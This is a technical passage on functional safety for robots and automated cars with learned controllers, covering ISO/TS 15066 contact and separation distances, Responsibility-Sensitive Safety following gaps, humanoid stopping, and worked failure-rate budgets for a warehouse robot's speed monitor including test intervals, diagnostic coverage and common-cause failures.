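*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit severely conservative, partly because the mass formula ignores the arm's posture and the direction of impact. That criticism fits the measurements for the back. For a trapped hand, however, the calculated limit can be too high, and Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the model in that case. The calculation is useful for choosing a starting speed, but it doesn't show that the limit is safe.

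### How far away a person must be

Where contact would be too dangerous, the envelope sets a minimum distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which is now binding under ISO 10218-2:2025:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

The standard is for industrial robot arms, but the same arithmetic works for the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot's monitor needs 0.1 seconds to react and its brake slows it at 2 metres per second squared. Unless a sensor measures the person's speed, the designer assumes the person is moving at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

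| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*h | Distance the person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.36 m | 0.40 m |
| *S*r | Distance the robot travels before the brake acts | 0.15 m | 0.03 m |
| *S*s | Braking distance | 0.56 m | 0.02 m |
| *C* | Distance a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| *Z*d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
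| *Z*r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| *S*p | Protective distance | 2.43 m | 0.81 m |

At full speed, more than half the distance comes from the person's walking. A faster brake therefore shortens both the robot's path and the time the person has to approach.

The inputs have to be consistent with each other. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm moving at 5 metres per second, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. The result is 0.236 metres, excluding *C* and *Z*d. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to 0.44 metres.

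The formula can also be solved for the highest speed allowed at the current distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With a person 2 metres away, the robot may approach at up to 1.41 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.57 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres the robot must stand still. A simpler arrangement uses a laser scanner with two fields, as in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). The robot stops when someone enters the inner field, slows in proportion to the person's distance in the outer one, and otherwise runs at its normal speed.

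Position limits need a similar allowance. To keep the warehouse robot behind a painted line, the monitor has to trigger braking at least 0.71 metres before the line, the sum of the reaction and braking distances. On robot arms, position limits mainly keep the tool away from heads and necks. DGUV says contact with the eyes or larynx must not be possible at any force.

### Following distance on the road

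*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules under which an automated car must guard only against what a careful driver could reasonably expect of others. A car cannot stop whenever another road user comes within a fixed distance, and it cannot prevent every collision by its own actions. The paper gives the example of a surrounded car, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

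For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. The following car is travelling at *v* and the car in front at *u*. The formula allows for the following car accelerating at *a* throughout its reaction time *ρ*, then braking at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at *B*.

In one example, a car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). With a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the follower and 8 for the leader, the safe distance is 40 metres. At or above that distance, the learned controller may accelerate and brake freely within the car's stated limits. If the gap becomes shorter, the car must begin a "proper response", in this case braking, within the reaction time. *Responsibility-Sensitive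 Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, notes that this response can worsen comfort and fuel use.

*B* is an assumption about another driver and another car. If the car in front braked at 12 instead of 8, the follower would need 49 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that ruling out every rear-end crash would mean always assuming that the car in front has a race car's brakes, and the automated car would then keep extremely long gaps. Even this would not cover a leader that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. *b* depends on the follower's tyres and the road. If rain cuts it from 4 to 3, the safe distance rises to 59 metres, so a car that follows the old rule and keeps 40 metres is too close.

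### Checking the limits on the machine

Engineers check a contact limit by making the robot strike or squeeze a fixed gauge, in which a spring reproduces the stiffness of the body part and a film records the pressure. DGUV specifies springs from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the forehead. If either the force or the pressure is too high, the integrator (the company that builds the robot into a workplace) lowers the speed or changes the design, for instance by adding padding, and measures again.

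Under a DGUV rule that is especially important for learned controllers, the measurement may not rely on any restriction that is not itself a safety function. The integrator has to switch such restrictions off or assume the worst case. The test therefore takes place at the highest speed and force the monitor allows, even if the network has learned to slow down near people.

Choosing where to test is harder. For an ordinary arm that repeats one path, DGUV considers a few selected contact points enough. A learned controller may move the arm to the same object by many paths, and Kirschner and colleagues found that the force changed substantially with the place of impact. The integrator would then have to measure across the whole permitted workspace or shrink it with position limits. The team estimated that testing three contact points and two body parts takes about five hours, and a factory would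 have to repeat the tests after every change to the robot's workplace.

The type of gauge also affects the result. *IFA's Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from DGUV's research institute, recommends at least one measurement with a hard gauge and one with a soft one. In its worked example, the limit is 250 newtons for the back of the hand, measured with the hard gauge, and 150 newtons for the arm, measured with the soft one. It also reports that many installations exceed the limits unnecessarily because someone set the safety parameters wrongly (a systematic fault).

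Tests should cover the complete application, because an arm that is safe on its own can carry a dangerous tool. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes testing the robot, tool and workpiece together, using the methods of ISO/PAS 5672.

For a separation limit, the corresponding test is an emergency stop at top speed with the heaviest load. If doubling the warehouse robot's total mass halves its deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the protective distance rises from 2.43 to 4.2 metres. If brake wear reduces the deceleration from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 3.02 metres. DGUV calls for yearly inspections and lists worn joints and brakes, crashes, replaced parts and program changes as reasons why contact forces may change. Under a strict reading, retraining the network is a program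 change. Measurements made at the monitor's limits should remain valid after retraining if they covered every place where the new network can cause contact.

### Tight limits and loose limits

If the warehouse used the 4.2-metre distance at all times, a lightly loaded robot would stop for people it could not have reached. These false trips waste time even if nobody disables the scanner. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues compared the standard distance rule with a filter that predicts the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration. The arm completed 41 laps under the standard rule and 994 with the filter. However, the filter also made the arm stray from its planned path, which could bring it into contact with other equipment. A second version of the filter, which restricts these detours, cut the average path error by 63%.

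The gain depends on better information about people. The experiment used a camera system that tracks 18 points on the body, and a real installation would need that tracking to be reliable enough for a safety function. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* proposes deep learning for a similar purpose, because integrators otherwise tend to fix one speed for the worst collision possible at the workplace. A network that decides when the robot may speed up is part of the safety function, which is usage level A1. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* instead adjusts the scanner's fields using records of where people have stood, but a visitor or a person retrieving a dropped tool may stand elsewhere.

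With a looser limit, more harm can occur while the machine stays within it. For example, the warehouse robot's limit is based on an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Someone running towards the robot at 3 metres per second from 2.43 metres away would reach it while it was still moving at about half a metre per second, even if every part of the monitor worked. Similarly, the pain limit at the pad of the non-dominant index finger is 270 newtons per square centimetre, but protecting 90% of the Mainz subjects from pain would require a limit of 84. If pressure rises in proportion to speed, the arm would then have to move at less than a third of its permitted speed.

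Measurements can show how many people a given pressure hurts, but the standards committee has to decide how many is acceptable when it sets the limit. That decision also affects the reliability calculation, because a PFH counts failures to enforce the limit and excludes injuries that occur within it.

### Harm that breaks no limit

A robot can stay within its speed, force and position limits and still hurt someone. If an arm that never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second drops a 5-kilogram box from 1.5 metres, the box hits the floor at 5.4 metres per second. Cutting power can itself cause the drop if the gripper needs power to hold the box.

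What a robot carries may matter more than how it moves. The machine-guard maker Axelent gives the example of a robot handling a syringe of poison, where the robot's speed and force hardly matter to the safety of the person beside it. ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes such cases from its scope, including the handling of molten metal, acids and radiating materials (ISO, 2025). Sharp tools are a more common case. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for blunt contact and, according to Kirschner and colleagues, requires designers to avoid sharp contact altogether.

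A slow, sustained press is harder to classify. An arm that holds a hand against a table with 100 newtons is under the force limit and nearly motionless. In the Mainz study, the force rose for some seconds until the person first felt pain, so the results are of little use for judging the harm to a hand trapped for ten minutes. The usual fallback of cutting the power can prolong the injury, because the brakes then close and hold the arm in place. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A monitor could also limit how long contact lasts, but its fallback would have to move the arm away from the person, which requires power and a correct choice of direction.

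### When cutting power makes the machine fall

Even a basic stop is a problem for a humanoid robot, which stays upright only while its controller keeps adjusting the legs and falls if the monitor cuts the power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, because machinery standards treat the unpowered state as the safe one.

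The Siemens team built a test cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When a person crossed it, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command to the robot over a wireless link. Established methods can give failure rates for everything up to that point. In a comparable Siemens emergency-stop design, detection and decision logic together fail dangerously about 6 times in a billion hours, far below the PL e limit. That design then cuts power with two contactors (heavy-duty switches), but the humanoid has to come to a balanced standstill using its ordinary walking controller and an onboard computer with no safety rating. Nobody has a PFH for that step, so the team does not claim a performance level for the whole chain.

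In Simplex terms, the fallback now depends on the complex part it should protect against. If the controller that keeps the robot upright has failed, a command to stand still may have no effect. Ding and colleagues mention another group's attempt to train a neural monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. They object that the monitor outputs a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

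Stopping time also varies, because a robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step. Each extra half second adds 0.8 metres to the protective distance to account for the person's approach alone. A falling robot can also strike someone standing about its own height away.

Existing standards offer little help in setting limits for robots that must balance. An IEEE (2025) report on humanoids found that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about. The new standard will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, with a second part on integration to follow. Work began in July 2025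 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

Until then, the most defensible limit for a humanoid is probably a separation distance that includes how far the robot could reach if it fell. If a fence or light curtain keeps everyone beyond that distance, the monitor can cut the power and let the robot drop.

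## Dividing a failure-rate target among the parts

Once designers have set the limits, they must decide how often each part of the monitor may fail. They start from a tolerable rate of harm and divide it among the sensor, the logic unit, the brake and the demands that the monitor misses even when no part has failed.

Engineers often set the tolerable rate by comparison with existing accident rates. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe an example from ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The result is the average distance between such collisions under human drivers, and the system may brake unintentionally no more than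 once in that distance, on average. The comparison is cautious in one respect, since many unintended stops hurt nobody, but it ignores the rear-end collisions that emergency braking fails to prevent. Engineers can also divide the rate by a safety factor. If forklifts in similar warehouses injured one person every 2 million hours, a factor of five would give the warehouse robot a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

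### The factor that an envelope changes

The division again uses the risk equation from Hess and colleagues. The harm rate is the rate of hazardous behaviour, *R*, multiplied by the probabilities that it leads to a critical event, that nobody controls the event and that severe harm follows. An envelope mainly changes the probability that nobody controls the event. It doesn't change how often the network makes errors or how often people stand in the aisle.

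The meaning of *R* depends on which event the designer starts counting from. The earlier robot calculation counted only speeding after the limiter had failed, which gave one target for the whole limiter. Dividing that target is easier if the designer starts from the network's error. *R* is then the demand rate, and the control factor is the share of demands that the monitor does not handle (one minus its coverage).

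*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) traces the equation to an annex of ISO 21448 and criticises its form. The equation covers a single hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same injury. In the paper's example, a sheet of ice from a lorry can hit a car that followed too closely or one that began to swerve and could not finish. The paper therefore replaces the single product with a sum of products, one for each combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event. For the warehouse robot, speeding is only one term in that sum. If dropping a load and reversing into somebody each had the same allowance as speeding, 10⁻⁷ per hour, the tolerable total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

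### A worked budget

The figures in this budget are invented. The tolerable rate of harm from speeding is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The network is better trained than the one in earlier examples and places a demand on the monitor once every ten hours instead of twice an hour. A person is within reach 10% of the time, and half of all contacts cause an injury. Without a monitor, the robot would injure someone 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³ times per hour, or once every 200 hours. To meet the target, the monitor can fail on at most one demand in 50,000.

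The designer gives half the budget, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, to injuries that happen because the monitor has broken down. Suppose the monitor tests itself every 8 hours and stops the robot if it finds a fault. A breakdown can begin at any moment between two tests, so it lasts 4 hours on average and causes 4 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 0.02 injuries. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁸ by 0.02 gives a permitted PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one breakdown in about 46 years of non-stop operation. The designer splits it as follows:

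| Part | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | The reading sticks at 1 metre per second |
| Logic unit | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | The output that holds the brake open stays on |
| Brake | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | The spring breaks |
| Common cause | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | A power surge damages the sensor and the logic unit |
| Total | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | |

The parts' failure rates are added together because the robot loses its protection when any one part fails. The designer can shift some of the allowed failure rate from one part to another, for example by buying a better sensor and a cheaper brake.

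The other half of the budget covers demands that the monitor misses while all its parts work. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁸ by the unprotected harm rate of 5 × 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁵, so a working monitor may miss at most 1 demand in 100,000.

### Demands that a working monitor misses

The two halves of the budget allow the same probability of failure. A monitor that breaks down 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, for 4 hours each time, is out of action for 1/100,000 of the time, so a demand has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving during a breakdown. The other half allows a 1 in 100,000 chance that a working monitor misses a demand.

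The target for breakdowns is much easier to meet than the target for demands missed by a monitor that is working properly. A PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ is in the SIL 1 band, which is the least demanding. Manufacturers publish failure rates for sensors and brakes, and an engineer who falls short of the target can test more often or fit a second sensor. None of this helps when a working monitor misses a demand. A self-test finds nothing because nothing is broken, and a second wheel sensor is wrong in the same way as the first.

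Suppose that 1 demand in 1,000 happens on a wet ramp, and that in a tenth of those cases the robot skids, which the wheel sensor cannot detect. These skids would occur in 1 demand in 10,000, ten times the whole allowance. To rule this out, the designer needs to know how often the network speeds on wet ramps, and no component data sheet contains that figure.

Dividing the budget differently does not help much either. If the designer gave nine tenths of it to missed demands, the allowance for them would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 56,000. Even a monitor that never broke down would have to handle all but 1 in 50,000 demands. For comparison, a PFD of 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) is the lower edge of SIL 4, the strictest band.

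The difficulty also depends on what the monitor measures. A limiter that reads wheel speed has few ways to miss a demand. A monitor that keeps the robot a minimum distance from people has more, because shelving can hide a person and the measured position is never exact.

### How often to test the monitor

*Reliability*, a guide from an industry group on functional safety, gives the usual formulas for how long a fault stays hidden. According to The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a part that fails dangerously *λ* times per hour, and that somebody tests every *T* hours, is out of action for an average share of the time equal to

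PFD = *λT*/2

If the machine keeps running during a repair that takes *M* hours, the formula becomes *λ*(*T*/2 + *M*). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, say the average repair may take a few hours when spare parts are available and the equipment is easy to reach. The budget has no repair term because the robot stops as soon as the self-test finds a fault. If it kept running for 2 hours until a technician came, each breakdown would last 6 hours and the permitted PFH would fall to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

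The simple formula works only if tests come much more often than injuries would. With a longer interval, somebody may get hurt before the next test. If the unprotected machine causes *h* injuries per hour, the share of breakdowns that injure someone before the next test is

1 − (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *hT*

For short intervals this is close to *hT*/2, and the harm rate is the unprotected harm rate times the PFD. For long intervals it approaches 1, and the harm rate is the rate of breakdowns, as in a PFH calculation. The PFD and PFH calculations are therefore limiting cases of the same formula. Hokstad (2014) calls the standard's division between them somewhat arbitrary, and *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* derives a single expression for low, medium and high demand.

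Applied to the robot, where *h* is 5 × 10⁻³, the curve gives these limits:

| Time between tests | Share of breakdowns that injure someone first | Permitted PFH |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 day | 6% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 week | 32% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 year | 98% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the self-test, and with only a yearly inspection, nearly every breakdown ends in an injury. The permitted PFH is then about 50 times lower and falls in the SIL 3 band. Under ISO 13849, a designer cannot claim so low a PFH for a single untested channel. According to ISO (2024), a draft technical report on PFH calculations, the rules cap the mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years per channel in every category except the highest. That cap equals 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so the robot would need a second channel.

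The yearly figure assumes that nobody notices a missed demand unless it hurts someone, which only one in 20 would do. If a separate speed recorder stopped the robot after the first missed demand, 5% of breakdowns would cause an injury instead of 98%, and a PFH of 10⁻⁶ would be enough even without a self-test. Hokstad also treats demands as tests when calculating the average PFD.

An assessor might still refuse to give credit for the 8-hour test. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020) explains that the simplified method of ISO 13849 requires more than 100 tests for every demand on a single-channel monitor, or at least 25 if the designer adds 10% to the PFH. The cookbook calls the safety from less frequent testing deceptive, because a demand can easily arrive before the next test.

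The budget includes only 1.25 tests per demand, so in about 31% of breakdowns a demand would come before the next test. To satisfy the rule, the robot would have to test itself about every 6 minutes, or every 24 minutes with the 10% addition. Fewer tests are enough under the budget because 95% of missed demands injure nobody. That 95% depends on estimates of where people stand and how badly a robot hurts them, which are less certain than the failure rate of a sensor.

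Hauke and colleagues also describe an alternative where the demand triggers the test. The limiter could check that the robot is slowing a tenth of a second after it releases the brake, and apply a second brake if it is not. ISO 13849 allows this if the check and the response are both faster than the hazard.

The same monitor can have two PFH figures because ISO calculates PFH from unmet demands, while the budget uses breakdowns. In 31% of breakdowns, a demand occurs before the next test, so the budget's 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ becomes about 8 × 10⁻⁷ by the ISO method. This moves the monitor from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 2 band. A designer who takes a PFH from a data sheet should check whether it is based on unmet demands or breakdowns.

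### Faults that the self-test cannot find

So far the self-test has found every breakdown. Real tests find only a share of dangerous failures, the diagnostic coverage (DC). The rest remain at a rate of

*λ*(undetected) = (1 − DC) × *λ*

In the budget, a breakdown that the self-test finds causes 0.02 injuries on average, while one that it cannot find causes nearly one. The permitted PFH is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by (0.02 × DC + 1 − DC):

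| Diagnostic coverage | Permitted PFH |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 60% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A self-test that misses one fault in ten cuts the permitted PFH to a sixth of its value. Running the test more often then has little effect, because most of the harm comes from faults the test cannot detect.

For a chain of parts, ISO averages the parts' diagnostic coverage, weighting each part by its failure rate. Suppose the self-test finds 99% of faults in the sensor and logic unit but only 60% of those in the brake, because it checks the brake's electrical current and not its grip. The weighted average is 82%, but the brake alone would have 4 × 10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour, eight times the entire allowance for breakdowns. The designer could solve this by having the robot drive slowly against its closed brake once a shift, which would test the grip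 directly.

Test equipment can also fail, which reduces the benefit of testing. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, a channel fails dangerously once in 100 years and has a diagnostic coverage of 90%. Sufficiently frequent tests reduce its PFH to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the untested rate. With the same coverage, test equipment that never failed would reduce it to a tenth of the untested rate.

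Some faults escape both the self-test and the technicians' periodic proof test. The 61508 Association assumes these faults last until someone replaces the part, so its PFD formula uses the replacement interval instead of *T*. When demands are frequent, an injury would usually reveal the fault long before then. The only remedies are a better test or a part with fewer such faults.

### Duplicate sensors and the beta factor

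A second speed sensor helps only if the two do not fail together. Engineers express this with the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a part's dangerous failures that disable both copies at once. For a pair that protects the machine as long as either copy works, and whose copies are tested at the same time, the 61508 Association gives

PFD = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2

The first term covers separate failures of both sensors in the same test interval. Its denominator is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring *λT*/2 would give, because the two sensors' chances of being broken rise together and are highest just before the test. The second term treats shared failures as if there were only one sensor.

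For the robot's sensor, *λ* is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and *T* is 8 hours, so a single sensor has a PFD of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. With a beta factor of 2%, a pair has a PFD of 9.6 × 10⁻⁸. The term for shared failures is over 3,000 times larger than the term for separate failures, so the second sensor reduces the PFD by a factor of 50, which is 1/*β*. At a beta factor of 10%, the reduction is only tenfold. A third sensor of the same type would add almost nothing, because the shared failures would disable it as well.

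The result therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. The table method in ISO 13849 fixes it at 2%. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the published version of the technical report on PFH, provides formulas that let designers use another value. According to the 61508 Association, testing the two sensors alternately instead of together halves the common-cause term, provided that anyone who finds a fault in one sensor checks the other immediately.

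The beta factor matters even for a monitor with only one of each part, because ISO then applies it to failures shared by the monitor and its test equipment. The budget allows 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ common-cause failures per hour, on the assumption that the self-test finds them within 8 hours. If the power surge also destroys the self-test, nearly every such failure ends in an injury. That alone would produce 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, twice the tolerable total. The self-test should therefore have its own power supply, and the robot should stop if it does not receive a test result on time.

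### When retraining raises the demand rate

Suppose the warehouse retrains its network to drive faster routes, and demands rise from 0.1 to 1 per hour. The unprotected harm rate rises to 0.05 per hour. If the monitor stays the same, breakdowns now cause about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour and missed demands cause 5 × 10⁻⁷. The total is more than nine times the tolerable rate, although every component is as reliable as before.

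The designer can correct the breakdown half by reducing the PFH to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ or by running the self-test every 48 minutes. For the other half, the healthy monitor may now miss only 1 demand in a million, and more frequent self-tests do not reduce how often it misses them.

A monitor without a self-test needs a PFH of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at either demand rate, because nearly every breakdown already ended in an injury. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) state in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that, for industrial plant in general, a rising demand rate tightens a PFD target but leaves a PFH target unchanged. This makes PFH the safer choice for a controller whose demand rate may drift, but only for hardware breakdowns. As the demand rate rises, the allowance for demands missed by a healthy monitor shrinks whichever measure is used.

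Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a safety valve that opens when gas pressure rises too high. The pressure sensor, logic unit and valve together fail dangerously 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. At two demands a year, the plant has to test them every 2,439 hours. At 20 demands a year, it has to test them every 244 hours, or every 24 hours if the tolerable accident rate is also a tenth as high. The researchers consider such frequent testing unrealistic and expect the added wear to make the equipment less reliable. They recommend counting successful responses to real demands as evidence that the equipment works, alongside regular tests.

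Wear is a problem for the robot's brake too. ISO calculates the failure rate of a wearing part as

*λ* = *n* / (10 × *B*)

where *n* is the number of operations per hour and *B* is the number of operations after which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously. The formula holds only until the part has completed *B* operations, when somebody must replace it. Suppose *B* is 22,500 and every self-test applies the brake once.

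| Situation | Brake operations per hour | Dangerous failures per hour | Replacement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 0.225 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 hours |
| Retrained network, test every 8 hours | 1.125 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 hours |
| Retrained network, test every 48 minutes | 2.25 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 hours |

The more frequent self-test raises the brake's failure rate to four times the allowance for the whole monitor, so it does not restore the budget as intended. The robot would need a brake that lasts ten times as many operations. Leaving the brake out of most self-tests would not be enough, because the hourly demands alone would give it a failure rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, which still exceeds that allowance.

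Retraining can also change how often people are in danger. Putze and colleagues object to treating the probabilities in the risk equation as independent of the machine, since a car's route planning affects which situations it meets. A warehouse network might learn a short cut through the packing area, where a person is within reach 30% of the time instead of 10%, and so triple the unprotected harm rate. The network may also make more errors near people. If seeing a person triggers its errors, someone could be within reach at half of all demands, even though people are nearby only 10% of the time. The unprotected harm rate would then be five times the budgeted figure. The equation needs the share of demands with a person within reach, which the designer can get only from records of the demands.

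The warehouse must therefore recheck the budget whenever it retrains the network. As a precaution, it can make the demand rate a condition of use. The lockout suggested earlier, after three interventions in an hour, would still allow almost 30 times the budgeted rate. A limit such as 20 interventions in 100 hours would keep the robot much closer to that rate.

### Faults without a failure rate

Even the figures for random failures are approximate. The 61508 Association warns that real failure rates often differ from the published norm by a factor of 3 in either direction, depending on the stress where the parts are installed. If the robot's parts failed three times as often as expected, breakdowns would cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour and exceed the whole budget, so a cautious designer would aim for a calculated PFH of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Industrial databases already provide some margin, because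 they tend to include failures that random hardware faults didn't cause.

Systematic faults have no comparable starting figure, and ISO excludes them from the PFH calculation. A wrong wheel diameter, for example, is in the limiter from its first day, so it does not occur at some rate per hour. The relevant quantity is the probability that the design contains such a fault.

A designer could try to put that probability into the budget. Suppose a flaw would make the limiter fail in 1 demand in 1,000, which is rare enough to survive acceptance tests, and would therefore cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour if present. To keep the expected harm within 5 × 10⁻⁸, the designer would have to be 99% sure that the flaw is absent, and the remaining 1% chance would use up the entire allowance for missed demands. Careful reviews make such confidence more reasonable, but the designer cannot get the 99% from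 the failure-rate tables or from the formulas for test intervals, diagnostic coverage and common-cause failures.

The budget also multiplies the demand rate by the probability of a miss, which assumes that the network's errors and the monitor's failures are independent. This assumption may be wrong if the same conditions cause both.

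## Probability models of a controller and its monitor

The multiplication in the warehouse robot's budget is correct as long as the probability of a miss applies to the demands that this particular network makes on the limiter. Engineers seldom have that figure and usually substitute one from testing the limiter by itself.

Suppose the limiter catches every case of speeding on a dry floor but misses 1 in 1,000 on a wet floor, where the wheels sometimes skid. The floor is wet 1% of the time. If an engineer tests the limiter by making the robot speed at random moments, it will miss 1 case in 100,000 on average, which is exactly what the budget allows. However, glare from a wet floor may also interfere with the network's camera. If half of the network's demands occur on wet floors, the limiter misses 1 demand in 2,000, which is 50 times the allowance.

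### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained the effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*, a quantity that later writers call the difficulty of *x*. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

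*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so on average the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

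The gap is much wider when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one hypothetical case, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Multiplying two programs' failure probabilities predicts that both fail on about 4 inputs in 100 million, but the formula gives 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as many. To get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, a designer would need 17 programs instead of the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

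These figures are averages over all the programs that teams might write, so two particular programs can still fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use deliberately different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between how difficult inputs are for each method, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

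A wet floor is hard for both a camera network and a wheel sensor, so the covariance may not be negative even though the two work very differently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, reviewed experiments on conventional software and found that adding a second, different program typically cuts the failure probability by a factor of ten to a hundred. By contrast, multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would give a factor of a thousand.

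### Coverage depends on the controller

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, showed that the reliability of a program with a checker is just as hard to predict as that of a program with a duplicate. Engineers tend to trust the checker more because checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For a given input and wrong output, a checker either raises the alarm or does not. Its coverage is the average of these results over all the wrong outputs, weighted by how often the main program produces each. Changing the main program therefore changes the weights and the coverage.

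For a machine whose demands fall into several types, this becomes

coverage = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

where *w* is the share of demands that belong to a type and *c* is the share of that type that the monitor handles. The monitor and its surroundings determine each *c*, but the controller determines each *w*.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of type X demands (speeding on a dry floor, say) and 50% of type Y (speeding with the wheels skidding). These percentages are far worse than the budget allows, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Retraining changes the demands in a month as follows:

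| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Type X demands | 90 | 5 |
| Type Y demands | 10 | 15 |
| All demands | 100 | 20 |
| Missed demands | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 | 0.05 + 7.5 = 7.55 |
| Coverage | 94% | 62% |

The network makes 80% fewer demands, but the number that the monitor misses rises by 28%. An engineer who assumed unchanged coverage would expect only 1.2 misses. A warehouse could cause such a shift by retraining its network on the monitor's log of interventions. That log would contain about 89 demands of type X and 5 of type Y, so the training would concentrate on errors that the monitor already catches.

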